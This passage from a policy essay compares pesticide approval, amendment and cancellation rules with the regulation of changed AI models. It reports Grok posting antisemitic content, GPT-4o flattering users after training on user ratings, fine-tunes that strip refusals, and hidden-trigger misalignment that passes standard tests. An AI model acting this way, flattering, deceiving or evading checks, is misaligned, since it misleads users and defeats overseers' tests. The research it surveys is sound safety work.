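The Commission accepted the principle. In a letter to the European Parliament, Kyriakides (2022), then the EU's health commissioner, agreed that authorities must ask for more data when a company's file can't settle the question of long-term toxicity. The Commission had already banned 144 co-formulants in 2021, most of them for long-term toxicity, and in 2023 it set criteria for banning others. Speaking for the Commission at an EFSA workshop that June, Nienstedt (2023) said in *Assessment of PPPs, including co-formulants* that both the EU and the national assessments must cover co-formulants.

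But the Commission did not make long-term studies of whole products a standard requirement, and Pesticide Action Network (PAN) Europe, a campaign group, challenged the 2023 criteria in court. The General Court dismissed the challenge in October 2025. However, PAN Europe's *EU Court rules that Member States must fully assess toxicity* reports that the court also said national authorities must reject an application that lacks enough data to evaluate its co-formulants. PAN Europe complains that 27 countries must now each assess the same chemicals, with no common list of the data companies must supply.

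The cypermethrin ruling two months later was stricter. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union (2026), the lower court had let the Commission infer that a product's long-term toxicity was not a problem because the Commission's scientists had said nothing about it. The higher court said somebody must establish this for at least one representative use. Safety sheets for each ingredient were not enough, because they do not show how the ingredients interact.

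The practical response has been slow. Williams (2026), in *Regulation 1107/2009*, reports that the Commission has merged lists from nine member states and EFSA into a single list of about 2,200 co-formulants, and that 12 more bans were on the way. Guidance on assessing whole products was still in preparation in May 2026. In June, an EFSA panel endorsed a draft review of methods for testing products' long-term toxicity. EFSA's *137th Panel Plenary meeting* (2026) records that, when asked whether those methods might become routine requirements, the panel replied that the review was an inventory and proposed no change to current practice. At the same meeting, the panel adopted an opinion on dropping tests on dogs. Long-term studies of every product would require many more animals when regulators are under pressure to use fewer.

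Cypermethrin itself stayed approved. PAN Europe's *European Commission delays ban on cypermethrin despite EU Court judgement* says the Commission took seven months to answer the ruling, then opened a review instead of withdrawing the approval. PAN Europe calls the approval illegal, but the court annulled part of the Commission's refusal to reconsider the approval, not the approval itself. Nearly seven years after Blaise, a company could still apply for approval without a long-term study of its whole product.

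### Instructions as an ingredient: Grok in July 2025

For AI, the base model corresponds to the active ingredient and the deployed system to the finished product. The instructions, filters, tools and access rules correspond to the other ingredients, and they can matter as much as surfactants do in a pesticide.

On 7 July 2025, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, updated the software behind Grok, its chatbot on the social network X, and Grok began posting antisemitic remarks and calling itself "MechaHitler". In the company's account, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the update caused Grok to depart from its intended behaviour. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* explains that an outdated instruction had been included by mistake in Grok's operating instructions and led it to copy the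 tone of the posts it was answering, including extremist ones. xAI said the underlying model was not at fault. It removed the old code and published the new instructions.

This explanation came from the company, which had an interest in protecting the model's reputation. Another model given the same instruction might have refused to write such posts. But if the account is even roughly right, a safety certificate for the base model would have remained accurate while the product was praising Hitler. Copying a user's tone is usually harmless, but it became dangerous in combination with this model and a feed full of extremist posts. Testing each part separately would miss that kind of interaction.

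xAI called the episode isolated. Two months earlier, though, it had blamed an unauthorised change of instructions when Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa.

### One model sold as two products

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 is for general use. When a user makes certain requests about hacking, biology, chemistry or copying Fable 5's abilities into another model, it passes them to an older, less capable model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic says this happens in less than 5% of sessions on average, and that the filters sometimes catch harmless requests. Mythos 5 lacks some of these safeguards, and only a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure companies can use it.

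This arrangement resembles EPA's practice of registering some pesticides for anyone to buy and restricting others to trained applicators. A single decision on the underlying model would suit neither Claude product. A regulator that judged the model by what it can do without filters might keep Fable 5 from the public unnecessarily, while one that judged it by Fable 5's behaviour would learn little about the dangers of Mythos 5.

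Anthropic also used something like the shortcut for copied pesticides. It tested Mythos 5 for misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving users, found little of it, and concluded that Fable 5 would behave similarly because the two share an underlying model. That seems reasonable, because rerouting a few requests shouldn't much affect how the model behaves in the rest. The same inference wouldn't work for misuse, because the two products are designed to differ there.

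### What the second examination would cover

A full two-level scheme for AI would need a decision on the base model and then a file for each deployed system, covering at least four parts:

| Part of the system | What the company would file | What testers would check |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The complete text, including anything software adds automatically | Behaviour with realistic and hostile users |
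| Filters | Blocked subjects, and what happens to a blocked request | How often attackers get through, and how often harmless requests fail |
| Tools | Every connected service, and what the model may do without a person's approval | The damage a mistaken or manipulated model could do |
| Access | Who may use the system, and how the company verifies them | Whether other people can get in |

The file would resemble the confidential statement of formula, but its limits would have to differ. A manufacturer can vary an ingredient by 3% with little effect, but one stray sentence in Grok's instructions was enough to change its behaviour. The company would therefore have to file the exact instructions, and the permitted ranges would apply to measured behaviour, such as the share of attacks that get past a filter. The next section covers how much can then change without a new approval.

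Blaise suggests testing the parts together. A model that finds flaws in software may be fairly safe when it can only describe them, but much less safe with a tool that lets it run code on other people's computers. In the cypermethrin case, the Commission had left it to national authorities to check whether its safety measures were realistic, and the court ruled that the Commission had to verify at least one safe use itself. A base-model developer should likewise have to show that at least one complete system, with ordinary instructions and tools, is safe. Otherwise the developer can leave safety to its customers while those customers rely on the developer's certificate.

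Testers would also need to examine the model without its safeguards. Farmers don't spray pure glyphosate, but anyone who steals a model's weights or downloads open ones can run the model without the developer's filters.

No office could examine every deployed system in depth, so most would need a quicker route like the one for copied pesticides. A business could cite the developer's tests if it used the model version and filters the developer had tested, added no tools and didn't widen access. A shop's customer-service bot might qualify, but the mortgage assistant from the first section reads customer records, so the bank would have to test what it had added.

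### A label for a product that can attempt almost anything

A pesticide label lists the product's permitted uses. If it names only wheat and barley, a farmer may not spray the product on lettuce, and inspectors can check compliance by testing the lettuce. US law generally lets farmers use a lower dose or treat an unlisted pest on a listed crop. EPA's scientists also use the list to decide which exposures to estimate, so each permitted use has some evidence behind it.

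A general-purpose model's nearest equivalent to a pesticide label is its developer's usage policy, which mostly lists what users may not do. Everything else is allowed, including uses that nobody has tested. Replacing the policy with a list of permitted uses wouldn't help much. A list that allowed "writing, research and programming" would cover both an ordinary office worker and someone writing a program to break into a hospital's network, while a list narrow enough to exclude the attack would also exclude most of what people pay for.

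The purpose of a request is also hard to see. A security engineer and a thief may ask for help finding the same flaw in the same code, and the thief can split the job into several innocent-looking questions. Residue on lettuce can show how a pesticide was used, but no similar trace shows whether the engineer or the thief made the request. The developer could search its logs, which would reduce everyone's privacy somewhat, but it can't search the logs of an open-weight model that someone else runs privately.

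AI developers have one advantage over pesticide manufacturers because they can build some of the label's restrictions into the product. A manufacturer can't make a weedkiller that stops working when someone sprays it on the wrong crop. Fable 5's filters enforce such restrictions imperfectly, and some legitimate users get weaker answers as a result.

A label for a general-purpose model would therefore work better if it restricted the conditions of use rather than the purposes. It could state that the model may not move money or run code on outside systems without a person's approval, that only verified users may have the version with fewer safeguards, and that nobody has tested the model for medical advice. A customer that builds a mortgage assistant on the model can then write an ordinary label for the assistant, with a short list of permitted uses, and remove the tools it doesn't need. Pesticide-style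 labels suit narrow systems like this assistant much better than they suit the general-purpose model it is built on.

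## Changes after approval: new formulas, model updates and fine-tunes

A pesticide registration covers one formula and one label, and companies often want to change them, for example because a supplier closes, a solvent becomes expensive, or the sales department wants a lemon scent. EPA could not review every change as if it were a new pesticide, so US rules sort changes by how much harm they could do.

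The default is strict. Under eCFR's *Registration Procedures*, any change to a registered product's composition, labelling or packaging requires an application for amended registration, and the company can't sell the changed product until EPA approves it. EPA may make exceptions for minor changes that have "no potential to cause unreasonable adverse effects". For some of these the company only has to notify EPA, and for others it doesn't have to do even that. EPA's *Pesticide Registration Notice (PR) 98-10* (1998) lists which changes take which route:

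| Route | What the company does | When it may sell the changed product | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | Nothing | At once | Correcting a typing error; most changes of package size |
| Notification | Sends a form with the changed text or formula | For most products, once EPA has received the form | A new brand name; a claim against another garden pest at the same dose |
| Accelerated amendment | Applies with the old and new formulas | After approval; EPA aims to answer within 45 days | A new dye making up no more than 1% of the product |
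| Ordinary amendment | Applies with whatever data the change requires | After approval | A claim against termites or mosquitoes |

Notification relies on the company's honesty. The company signs a statement that it has changed nothing else, and knowingly making a false statement is a federal offence. EPA normally screens notifications within 30 days and can demand a full application instead. It also audits notifications, and if a company used the wrong route, EPA can start enforcement without first letting the company apply properly.

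The list is now 28 years old. EPA published a draft replacement on 31 December 2025 and took comments until 23 March 2026, according to EPA's *PRN 98-10*, but it does not seem to have issued a final version. Bergeson, Burchi and Lateulere (2026) explain in *EPA Releases Draft Pesticide Registration Notice 2026-NEW* that the draft would let companies make more changes by notification and end a 60-day wait for disinfectants and other antimicrobial products. It would also tighten a few rules, for example by requiring an amendment for some changes to first-aid instructions. An AI regulator would have to update a list like this more often.

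### Europe's rule against adding up small changes

The European Commission's *Guidance document on significant and non-significant changes of the chemical composition* (2012) covers changes to co-formulants. A company that replaces a co-formulant with the same amount of a chemically equivalent one only has to notify the national authority, which should answer within six weeks. Most other swaps, additions, removals and changes of amount count as significant and need an assessment. Changing the amount of active substance, or turning a liquid into granules, requires a new application for authorisation.

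The Commission refused to set a general percentage below which a change needs no new studies. A 5% change in a dispersant, which keeps particles spread evenly through a liquid, might significantly alter how the product behaves, while a 5% change in a colorant should make no difference. The guidance does give percentages for the narrower question of whether to reassess the product's hazards. An ingredient that makes up more than a quarter of the product may vary by up to 5% of its original amount without triggering a reassessment, and one that makes up between 1% and 2.5% may vary by up to 30%.

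Companies also may not change a formula significantly through a series of "minor" steps. Authorities must compare each new version with the formula that last had a full assessment. Without this rule, a company could cut a dispersant by 9% five times and end up with 62% of the original amount. The new composition should also get a new identifier, so that nobody confuses it with the old one.

Even deciding whether two ingredients are the same takes some judgment. A standard from EPPO, the plant protection organisation for Europe and the Mediterranean, notes that co-formulants with different chemical registry numbers may be equivalent, while two with the same number can differ significantly in their degree of ethoxylation, which affects how a surfactant behaves. The company therefore has to explain why it considers two co-formulants equivalent.

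### The same ingredient from a new factory

A pesticide maker may also want to buy its active ingredient from another factory, whose version may contain different impurities. The European Commission's *Guidance Document on the Assessment of the Equivalence of Technical Materials* (2012) sets out a test of technical equivalence, which determines whether the impurities make the new material more harmful than the material regulators originally assessed. The test applies to a new manufacturer, a new site or process, and the move from pilot production to a full-scale plant.

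The first stage uses only chemical analysis. The new material passes if it is at least as pure as the original and contains no new impurities. Impurities that regulators consider hazardous may not exceed their original limits. Other impurities may exceed theirs by up to 3 grams per kilogram if the original limit is 6 grams per kilogram or less, and by up to 50% if it is higher.

If the material's impurities fail this stage, toxicologists look at them individually. They rely on existing information as far as possible and ask for new animal tests only when there is a definite concern. The new material generally fails if its impurities would require a lower safe exposure level or a more severe hazard classification.

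Most applications can therefore end with a laboratory report, and moving production to another town does not by itself require repeating two years of rat studies. The guidance excludes micro-organisms and poorly defined mixtures such as plant extracts, for which a list of components is much less useful for predicting what the material will do.

### One solvent swap

Suppose the supplier of a solvent used in an insecticide raises its price, and the insecticide's maker finds the same chemical elsewhere. If EPA required the maker to name its solvent supplier, it sends EPA a notification of the change. Otherwise, it can switch without telling anyone.

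The company then decides to use 60.4% solvent and 9.6% emulsifier. Under the standard limits in the previous section, the solvent may range from 58.2% to 61.8% and the emulsifier from 9.5% to 10.5%, so another notification is enough. EPA's *Pesticide Registration Manual* adds that the company has to know what the ingredient is made of. The company could not use notification to change a solvent blend whose recipe the supplier keeps secret, because EPA would first need that recipe from the supplier.

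Next, the company wants to replace the solvent with a different chemical, which requires an amended registration. The company can use the accelerated route if the new solvent does the same job and is on EPA's list of inert ingredients, the amount of active ingredient stays the same, and the company's existing data remain valid. Because people eat the vegetables, the new solvent must also be exempt from residue limits.

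Acetone looks like a good candidate, since eCFR's *Inert ingredients used pre- and post-harvest* exempts it as a solvent. But acetone catches fire easily, so the label would probably need a stronger fire warning. A change in physical properties that requires a label change disqualifies the application from accelerated review, so the company has to file an ordinary amendment. It also can't keep the acetone version as an "alternate formulation" under the same registration, because alternate formulations must have identical label text.

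In the EU, this swap would replace 60% of the product. Authorities may generally require new toxicity studies once a change exceeds 10% of the formulation. The company would also have to submit data on storage stability and studies or statements on crop damage, human health and wildlife. If it had only replaced ethylene glycol with propylene glycol, it could have skipped new tests of physical and chemical properties.

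In this example, both the size of the change and the ingredient's function matter. The sorting works because chemists know roughly how a new solvent will affect a spray before anyone tests it.

### Why chemists can sort changes in advance

EPA can check a product against its filed formula because the Code of Federal Regulations requires companies to provide a laboratory method for measuring each active ingredient and any other ingredient or impurity that EPA considers toxicologically significant. Selling a product whose composition differs from the filed formula is illegal, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Durnell*, so an inspector doesn't have to show that the altered product hurt anyone.

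Small changes in composition also usually have small effects, and specialists often know the exceptions in advance. For example, EPA doesn't allow companies to change inert ingredients by notification in rodent baits, where smell and taste matter, or in antifouling paints, where the change could alter how fast the poison escapes into the water. Because one batch behaves much like the next, a toxicity study on a few kilograms can support the sale of thousands of tonnes.

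For AI, the measurement is easier. A developer can compute a digital fingerprint of a model's weights, which changes if even one number changes, and so can prove that two copies are identical more precisely than a chemist could with two bottles. But if the fingerprints differ, the developer can't tell from them what effect the difference will have. Counting how many weights changed, or by how much, doesn't help much either. In this respect a model is closer to the micro-organisms that the equivalence guidance leaves out.

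### Small fine-tunes with large effects

The best-known early evidence came in 2023 from Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples of an assistant obeying harmful requests, which cost less than 20 cents. A stronger model, GPT-4, graded its answers to 330 harmful requests. Fine-tuning raised the share of answers with the worst grade from 1.8% to 88.8%.

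Ordinary data weakened the safeguards too. After training on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. Developers retired these models long ago, but the study showed that a customer could accidentally undo much of a developer's safety training.

In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported a stranger effect in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with code that contained undisclosed security holes, then asked it eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. Training on secure code did not produce the effect, nor did training on the same insecure code when the user requested it for a computer security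 class.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced this at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice. For each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, they generated 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training GPT-4o on wrong answers in any field made it broadly misaligned. A version trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, so an inspector who skimmed the training data for anything alarming could easily approve the worse set.

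*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that alignment fell in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and in two large models from Alibaba's Qwen family after the same insecure-code training. The Qwen fine-tunes used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones. A rule that exempted changes below a certain file size would therefore exempt these fine-tunes.

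The damage also varies from question to question. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on a test question before fine-tuning could help predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. Testers might eventually use this to choose the questions most likely to expose a bad change. For now, they have to ask a wide range of questions and may still miss the weak spots.

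### A fine-tune that passes the usual test

After a model is changed, a regulator's sensible default is to repeat the safety tests without considering how it was changed, but *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can fail.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on a set of recipes. Of these, 20% were fish recipes containing a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The fine-tuned model gave no misaligned answers to the standard eight questions and did as well as the original on a truthfulness test. The researchers then reworded the questions to mention the sea. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the question described being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, and 4.3% of the time when it asked how to make quick money in the maritime industry.

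The gap was much wider for insecure code, which the researchers mixed with ordinary helpful conversations in different proportions. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions. But when it was instructed to format its answers as Python code, the rate was 25%. With that instruction, the rate was 22.3% even when only 20% of the mixture was insecure code.

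Reducing the insecure code from 90% to 20% hardly reduced the misalignment, which is a problem for any rule based on the amount of bad data. On some questions, misalignment peaked at an intermediate amount of insecure code and fell as the amount increased further. A regulator could not set a safe threshold from a dose-response curve like that.

These experiments were small and artificial, as Dubiński and colleagues acknowledge. Few companies would deliberately train a model on poisonous recipes, but a huge training set may contain some bad examples mixed with good ones, and that kind of mix hid the problem here. Anyone testing a fine-tune should therefore include questions that resemble the new training data. An outside tester without access to that data wouldn't know to ask about fish, for example.

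### Changes that left safety intact

Many changes are harmless, so reviewing every fine-tune as if it were dangerous would waste most of the effort. When Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on correct answers in the same fields, it did not become misaligned. Training on ordinary human-written answers caused broad misalignment only when the resulting model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

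This seems to conflict with Qi's finding that fine-tuning on everyday data weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards, probably because the two teams ran different tests. Qi's team measured whether a model obeyed harmful requests, and Wang's team measured whether it volunteered malicious answers to questions that mostly weren't harmful. A fine-tuned model could easily do well on one test and badly on the other, so retests after a change need to cover both.

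Wang and colleagues also repaired a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. After further training on about 200 harmless examples, it no longer gave misaligned answers to their questions. Dubiński and colleagues later tried a similar repair with up to 10,000 helpful and harmless examples. Their repaired models could do well on the standard questions and still give misaligned answers when the prompt contained something related to code, so some of the apparent repair may have only hidden the misalignment.

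Examining a model's internal activity might help detect misalignment after fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning and found a pattern associated with toxic characters that was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening this pattern in the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment. In some cases, the pattern was detectable before the model's answers showed misalignment.

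This is the closest AI equivalent of the laboratory method that pesticide companies must give EPA. It requires access to the model's internals, which a developer has but an outside customer usually doesn't. It would also have to work on models that misbehave only when someone mentions fish, where the pattern might not appear during an ordinary test.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Developers' own updates can also go wrong. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. It soon began flattering users excessively, praising bad ideas and encouraging their anger and impulsive decisions. This sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, can be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis.

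OpenAI explained the failure a week later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. It had combined several changes meant to make better use of users' feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and more recent data. One used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers as an additional reward during training. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI thought that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. People also tend to give a thumbs-up to agreeable answers.

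The update had gone through OpenAI's usual checks. It did well in automated tests, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests that OpenAI used to decide whether to launch a model measured sycophancy, so these impressions were its only evidence against the favourable results. OpenAI launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

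By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It said afterwards that it would treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, add sycophancy to its tests, and announce even subtle updates.

Under a system like EPA's, OpenAI would probably have filed this update as a minor one, because the product kept its name and purpose and the stated changes were improvements to how it used feedback and memory. A duty to notify would still have been useful, since outsiders could have tested for sycophancy on the first day. A duty to wait for approval would have helped only if the regulator had thought to test for sycophancy, which OpenAI had not.

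The EU's rule on successive small changes also applies here. OpenAI made several updates to GPT-4o's personality in the year after its launch. If testers compare each version only with the one before, a model can become steadily more flattering without any update failing. Testers should compare each version with the last one that had a full review, and each new version should have its own public identifier.

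### Four rules for changed models

Regulators have so far proposed four main ways to decide which changes to an AI product need attention.

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system, such as software that ranks job applicants, needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". This means a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects whether the system meets the Act's requirements, or any change to the purpose for which the system was assessed. An outsider who makes such a change takes on the original provider's duties. The weakness is that someone has to know whether a change affects compliance before deciding whether to test it. After the fish experiment, a company could honestly conclude that its fine-tune had changed nothing.

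Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies another company's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original model's figure is unknown, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold. The new provider's duties cover only the modification. Later training by the original developer counts as part of the same model, so the developer's existing duties continue without a new approval.

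By a rough calculation, every harmful fine-tune described above would fall far below that threshold. Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, so a modifier would have to use about 1.3 × 10^25 to reach the threshold. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so fine-tuning that model on 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each would take about 7 × 10^18 operations, nearly two million times fewer.

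The guideline measures the wrong thing for a test of danger. It makes more sense as a way to decide who should write a model's documentation, because it would be unreasonable to ask every small business that adapts a model to document it as if the business had built the whole thing.

California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law doesn't define that phrase, but large developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial enough to report. This allows for differences between companies, but it also lets each company set its own criteria without an official reviewing them in advance. The law counts later fine-tuning towards its threshold of 10^26 operations, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by splitting training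 into stages. It is less clear how the law treats an outsider who slightly modifies a model already above the threshold.

In 2022, Congress gave the FDA the power to approve changes to medical devices in advance. A company that makes software for finding tumours in scans, for example, can submit a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the changes the company intends to make and how it will collect data, retrain the software and test it, and assesses the benefits and risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. A change outside the plan may need a new submission.

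| Rule | Harmful change it would miss | Harmless change it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, substantial modification | The GPT-4o update, since a general chatbot is not normally a high-risk system | Using a well-tested hiring tool for internal promotions, if that was not part of its assessed purpose |
| One-third guideline | Ten examples that remove a model's refusals | A very large training run on medical textbooks or a neglected language |
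| SB 53 | An update that the developer doesn't consider substantial | A big upgrade that makes a model faster and no more dangerous |
| FDA change plan | A planned change that causes a harm the plan doesn't test for | A simple fix that nobody thought to include |

The FDA's approach is the best of the four for narrow systems. A tumour detector's performance can be measured, so its maker can promise not to release an update that misses more tumours than the previous version. The approach is less reliable for general-purpose models. The GPT-4o update, for example, would have passed a plan built on OpenAI's existing tests. Such a plan could still work for routine updates if the regulator held some of the tests itself and could add new ones after each incident.

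Pesticide law offers a way to combine these rules. Developers could notify the regulator of every change to a model's weights and release the changed model at once if it passed an agreed set of tests. A change would need approval first if the test results moved outside set limits, or if it gave the model a new kind of ability or removed a safeguard. This would sort changes by measured effects, because nobody can yet sort them reliably by size.

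Urgent security fixes would need an exception. In May 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, EPA temporarily changed its notification rules. It later required companies to apply to make permanent any changes they had made under the temporary rules. EPA needed more time than planned to review those applications, so it moved the deadline from September 2022 to March 2023. Letting companies act first is reasonable in an emergency, but the regulator still has to review the changes afterward, and the applications arrive all at once.

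### Fine-tunes by outsiders

Pesticide law rarely has to deal with products altered by third parties. Only the company that holds a registration can apply to change it, and anyone who bought Roundup, added something to it and sold the mixture would need their own registration.

AI companies let customers alter their products as a normal service. In most of the GPT experiments above, the researchers sent their training data to OpenAI, which ran the training and kept the resulting model on its own servers. The developer is well placed to control this kind of fine-tune because it can screen the data, test the new model before the customer uses it, and refuse to run it.

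Screening the customer's data for harmful content isn't enough. In one experiment, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples that contained nothing harmful and only trained it to identify itself as an absolutely obedient agent. Its rate of harmful answers rose to about 87%. The developer, as the only party with both the data and the model, should therefore test the finished model with questions based on the customer's data as well as the standard ones.

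Open-weight models are much harder. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, passed two million models in 2025. That September, Alibaba counted more than 170,000 models derived from its Qwen family alone, and the number has probably grown much larger since. These counts are rough. Many of the derivatives are compressed copies or abandoned experiments that hardly anyone uses, while the fine-tunes that companies keep on their own computers don't appear. A derivative may also be missing from its parent's count because its uploader didn't name the parent.

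No agency could review every derivative model individually. If just 1% of the Qwen derivatives needed a proper review, there would be 1,700 cases, more than twice as many as EPA had on its pesticide list in 2025. EPA can also order known manufacturers to supply data, whereas many of the model developers would be identified only by a username.

Automatic screening could cover far more models. Asking each of 170,000 models the standard eight questions 30 times would produce about 41 million answers, which is manageable for a large hosting company. The screening would find models that openly recommend robbing banks but miss most of those with a hidden trigger, and anyone could avoid it by sharing their model elsewhere.

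A regulator could then reserve closer review for fine-tunes that reach many people or do sensitive work. A company that offers a modified model to a million users, or uses one to advise patients, is easy enough to identify. Such a company could cite the base model's results only for properties that its own tests showed still held after fine-tuning. A student who uploads a model that writes limericks would only have to name the parent model.

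A developer can also test the effects of outsiders' likely changes to an open-weight model before releasing the weights. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. It trained a version to be as good as possible at dangerous biology and hacking, and concluded that even this version did not reach the level its safety framework classes as high risk. Such a test can't cover every fine-tune someone might attempt, and better training methods will make it out of date. But it gives a regulator evidence about a range of likely changes early enough to influence the release.

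## Cancelling, suspending and recalling

If no change to a pesticide's formula or label can make it acceptable, EPA can cancel the registration, and it can suspend sales while it decides whether to do so. EPA has often taken years to use these powers, and registrations usually end because the company agrees to give them up.

### The steps of a cancellation

To cancel a pesticide's registration, EPA issues a notice of intent to cancel that gives its reasons and the facts behind them. Under the U.S. Code, it must send the Secretary of Agriculture a copy at least 60 days before issuing the notice, with an analysis of the effects on farming and food prices. The Secretary has 30 days to comment, and EPA must publish any comments along with its reply. EPA also consults its Scientific Advisory Panel, a group of outside scientists. It may skip both consultations if it has to suspend the pesticide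 to prevent an imminent hazard to human health.

The cancellation takes effect after 30 days unless the company corrects the problem or someone the cancellation would harm, such as a grower, requests a hearing. The hearing is much like a trial. The two sides exchange documents and witness lists, and an administrative law judge hears testimony. The judge can refer scientific questions to a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, which has 60 days to report. The losing side can appeal the judge's initial decision within EPA, currently to the Environmental Appeals Board. EPA must consider restricting the pesticide's uses before it cancels the registration. A federal appeals court can review the final order.

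The company has the burden of persuasion throughout, but it can keep selling the pesticide until the final order.

Hornstein blamed much of the delay on this trial-like hearing. He found that Congress had added it in 1964 as a political trade for abolishing protest registrations, not because anyone had shown that it led to better decisions. A former EPA lawyer he quotes recalled that the agency's seven pesticide attorneys could handle at most two or three full hearings at once, so their superiors pressed them to compromise. William Reilly, who ran EPA under the first President Bush, complained in 1989 that the country stopped trading in bad stock "faster than it gets rid of a bad pesticide".

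Hornstein wanted to replace the formal hearing, which Congress has kept, with a mostly written procedure. The company would receive EPA's detailed reasons and data, have time to answer, and could argue that the deciding official was biased. It could cross-examine witnesses only if it showed that this was likely to make the decision more accurate. Hornstein thought that cross-examining scientists usually revealed how much they disagreed without giving the judge a reason to prefer one of them. He acknowledged that a registration is a form of property, so the Constitution requires a fair procedure before the government takes it away, but argued that his procedure would be fair enough.

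### Stopping sales before the hearing ends

Because cancellation is so slow, EPA can suspend a registration in the meantime if continued use would be an "imminent hazard". The harm doesn't have to be visible yet. Courts have asked whether serious harm is substantially likely during the year or two that a cancellation usually takes. EPA's *Pesticides; Emergency Order Suspending the Registrations of All Pesticide Products* (2024), the order that stopped sales of the weedkiller DCPA, sets out the legal tests and estimates how long each kind of hearing would take:

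| Procedure | What EPA must find | Sales during the hearing | Expected length of hearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | The product no longer meets the standard for registration | Continue | At least 18 months |
| Ordinary suspension | Serious harm is likely before a cancellation hearing could end | Continue | About four months |
| Emergency suspension | Serious harm is likely before a suspension hearing could end | Stop at once | About four months |

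In an ordinary suspension, the company has five days to request a hearing, which must normally start within another five. After the evidence has been presented, the presiding officer has ten days to recommend a decision and EPA's head has seven days to make it. The law sets no limit on the time for presenting evidence, which is probably why EPA expects the process to take months. EPA must start a full cancellation at the same time as the suspension. Hornstein criticised this link because an agency that wants only a temporary stop has to prepare for two hearings.

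In an emergency, EPA can stop sales before telling the company. The order expires if EPA doesn't issue a notice of intent to cancel within 90 days. The company can ask a district court to put the order on hold, but the court considers only whether EPA acted arbitrarily or broke the procedural rules.

EPA has rarely used its emergency suspension power. In October 1986 it suspended about 300 products containing the weedkiller dinoseb. Four companies requested a hearing, then withdrew their requests within two weeks, according to a Justice Department brief. EPA issued its next emergency suspension in August 2024, against DCPA.

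After publishing its assessment of DCPA in May 2023, EPA spent about a year discussing restrictions with the manufacturer, AMVAC. AMVAC gave up most of its DCPA products and asked to end their use on turf. In April 2024, the month that EPA first warned the public, according to the Environmental Protection Network, AMVAC said it had stopped selling its last product for farmers. But farmers could still legally spray what they had, and AMVAC could resume sales at any time because EPA had no way to enforce the company's promise.

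EPA estimated that growers of bok choy, collards and kale might lose up to 20% of their gross revenue without DCPA, and that broccoli and cabbage growers who could hire people to weed by hand would pay about $40 more per acre. It expected almost no effect on shoppers.

AMVAC offered to cancel its remaining registrations 13 days after the emergency order, according to EPA's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Current Status of Dimethyl Tetrachloroterephthalate*. Stopping sales led to an offer that a year of negotiation had failed to produce. The final cancellation came 77 days after the order. But EPA had waited a long time to declare an emergency, issuing the order almost 15 months after the assessment.

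### Product that people already have

After EPA cancels a pesticide's registration, bottles of it remain in shops and barns. EPA may let people sell or use up these existing stocks if that fits the purposes of the law. Under a 1991 policy, it generally refuses if it cancelled the pesticide over safety concerns, unless someone shows that the benefits of using the stocks exceed the risks. EPA banned all use of DCPA stocks, and growers could move them only to return them. AMVAC ran a voluntary return programme.

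EPA can order a recall once it has both suspended and cancelled a registration. Under the U.S. Code, it can ask the company to submit a voluntary recall plan within 60 days or impose a plan by regulation. The plan must state how far down the distribution chain the recall goes and how the company will check that it worked. EPA may also require a company to show in advance that it has enough money to carry out a recall. Manufacturers, sellers and commercial applicators must tell EPA and local officials how much of a suspended or cancelled pesticide they hold and where it is.

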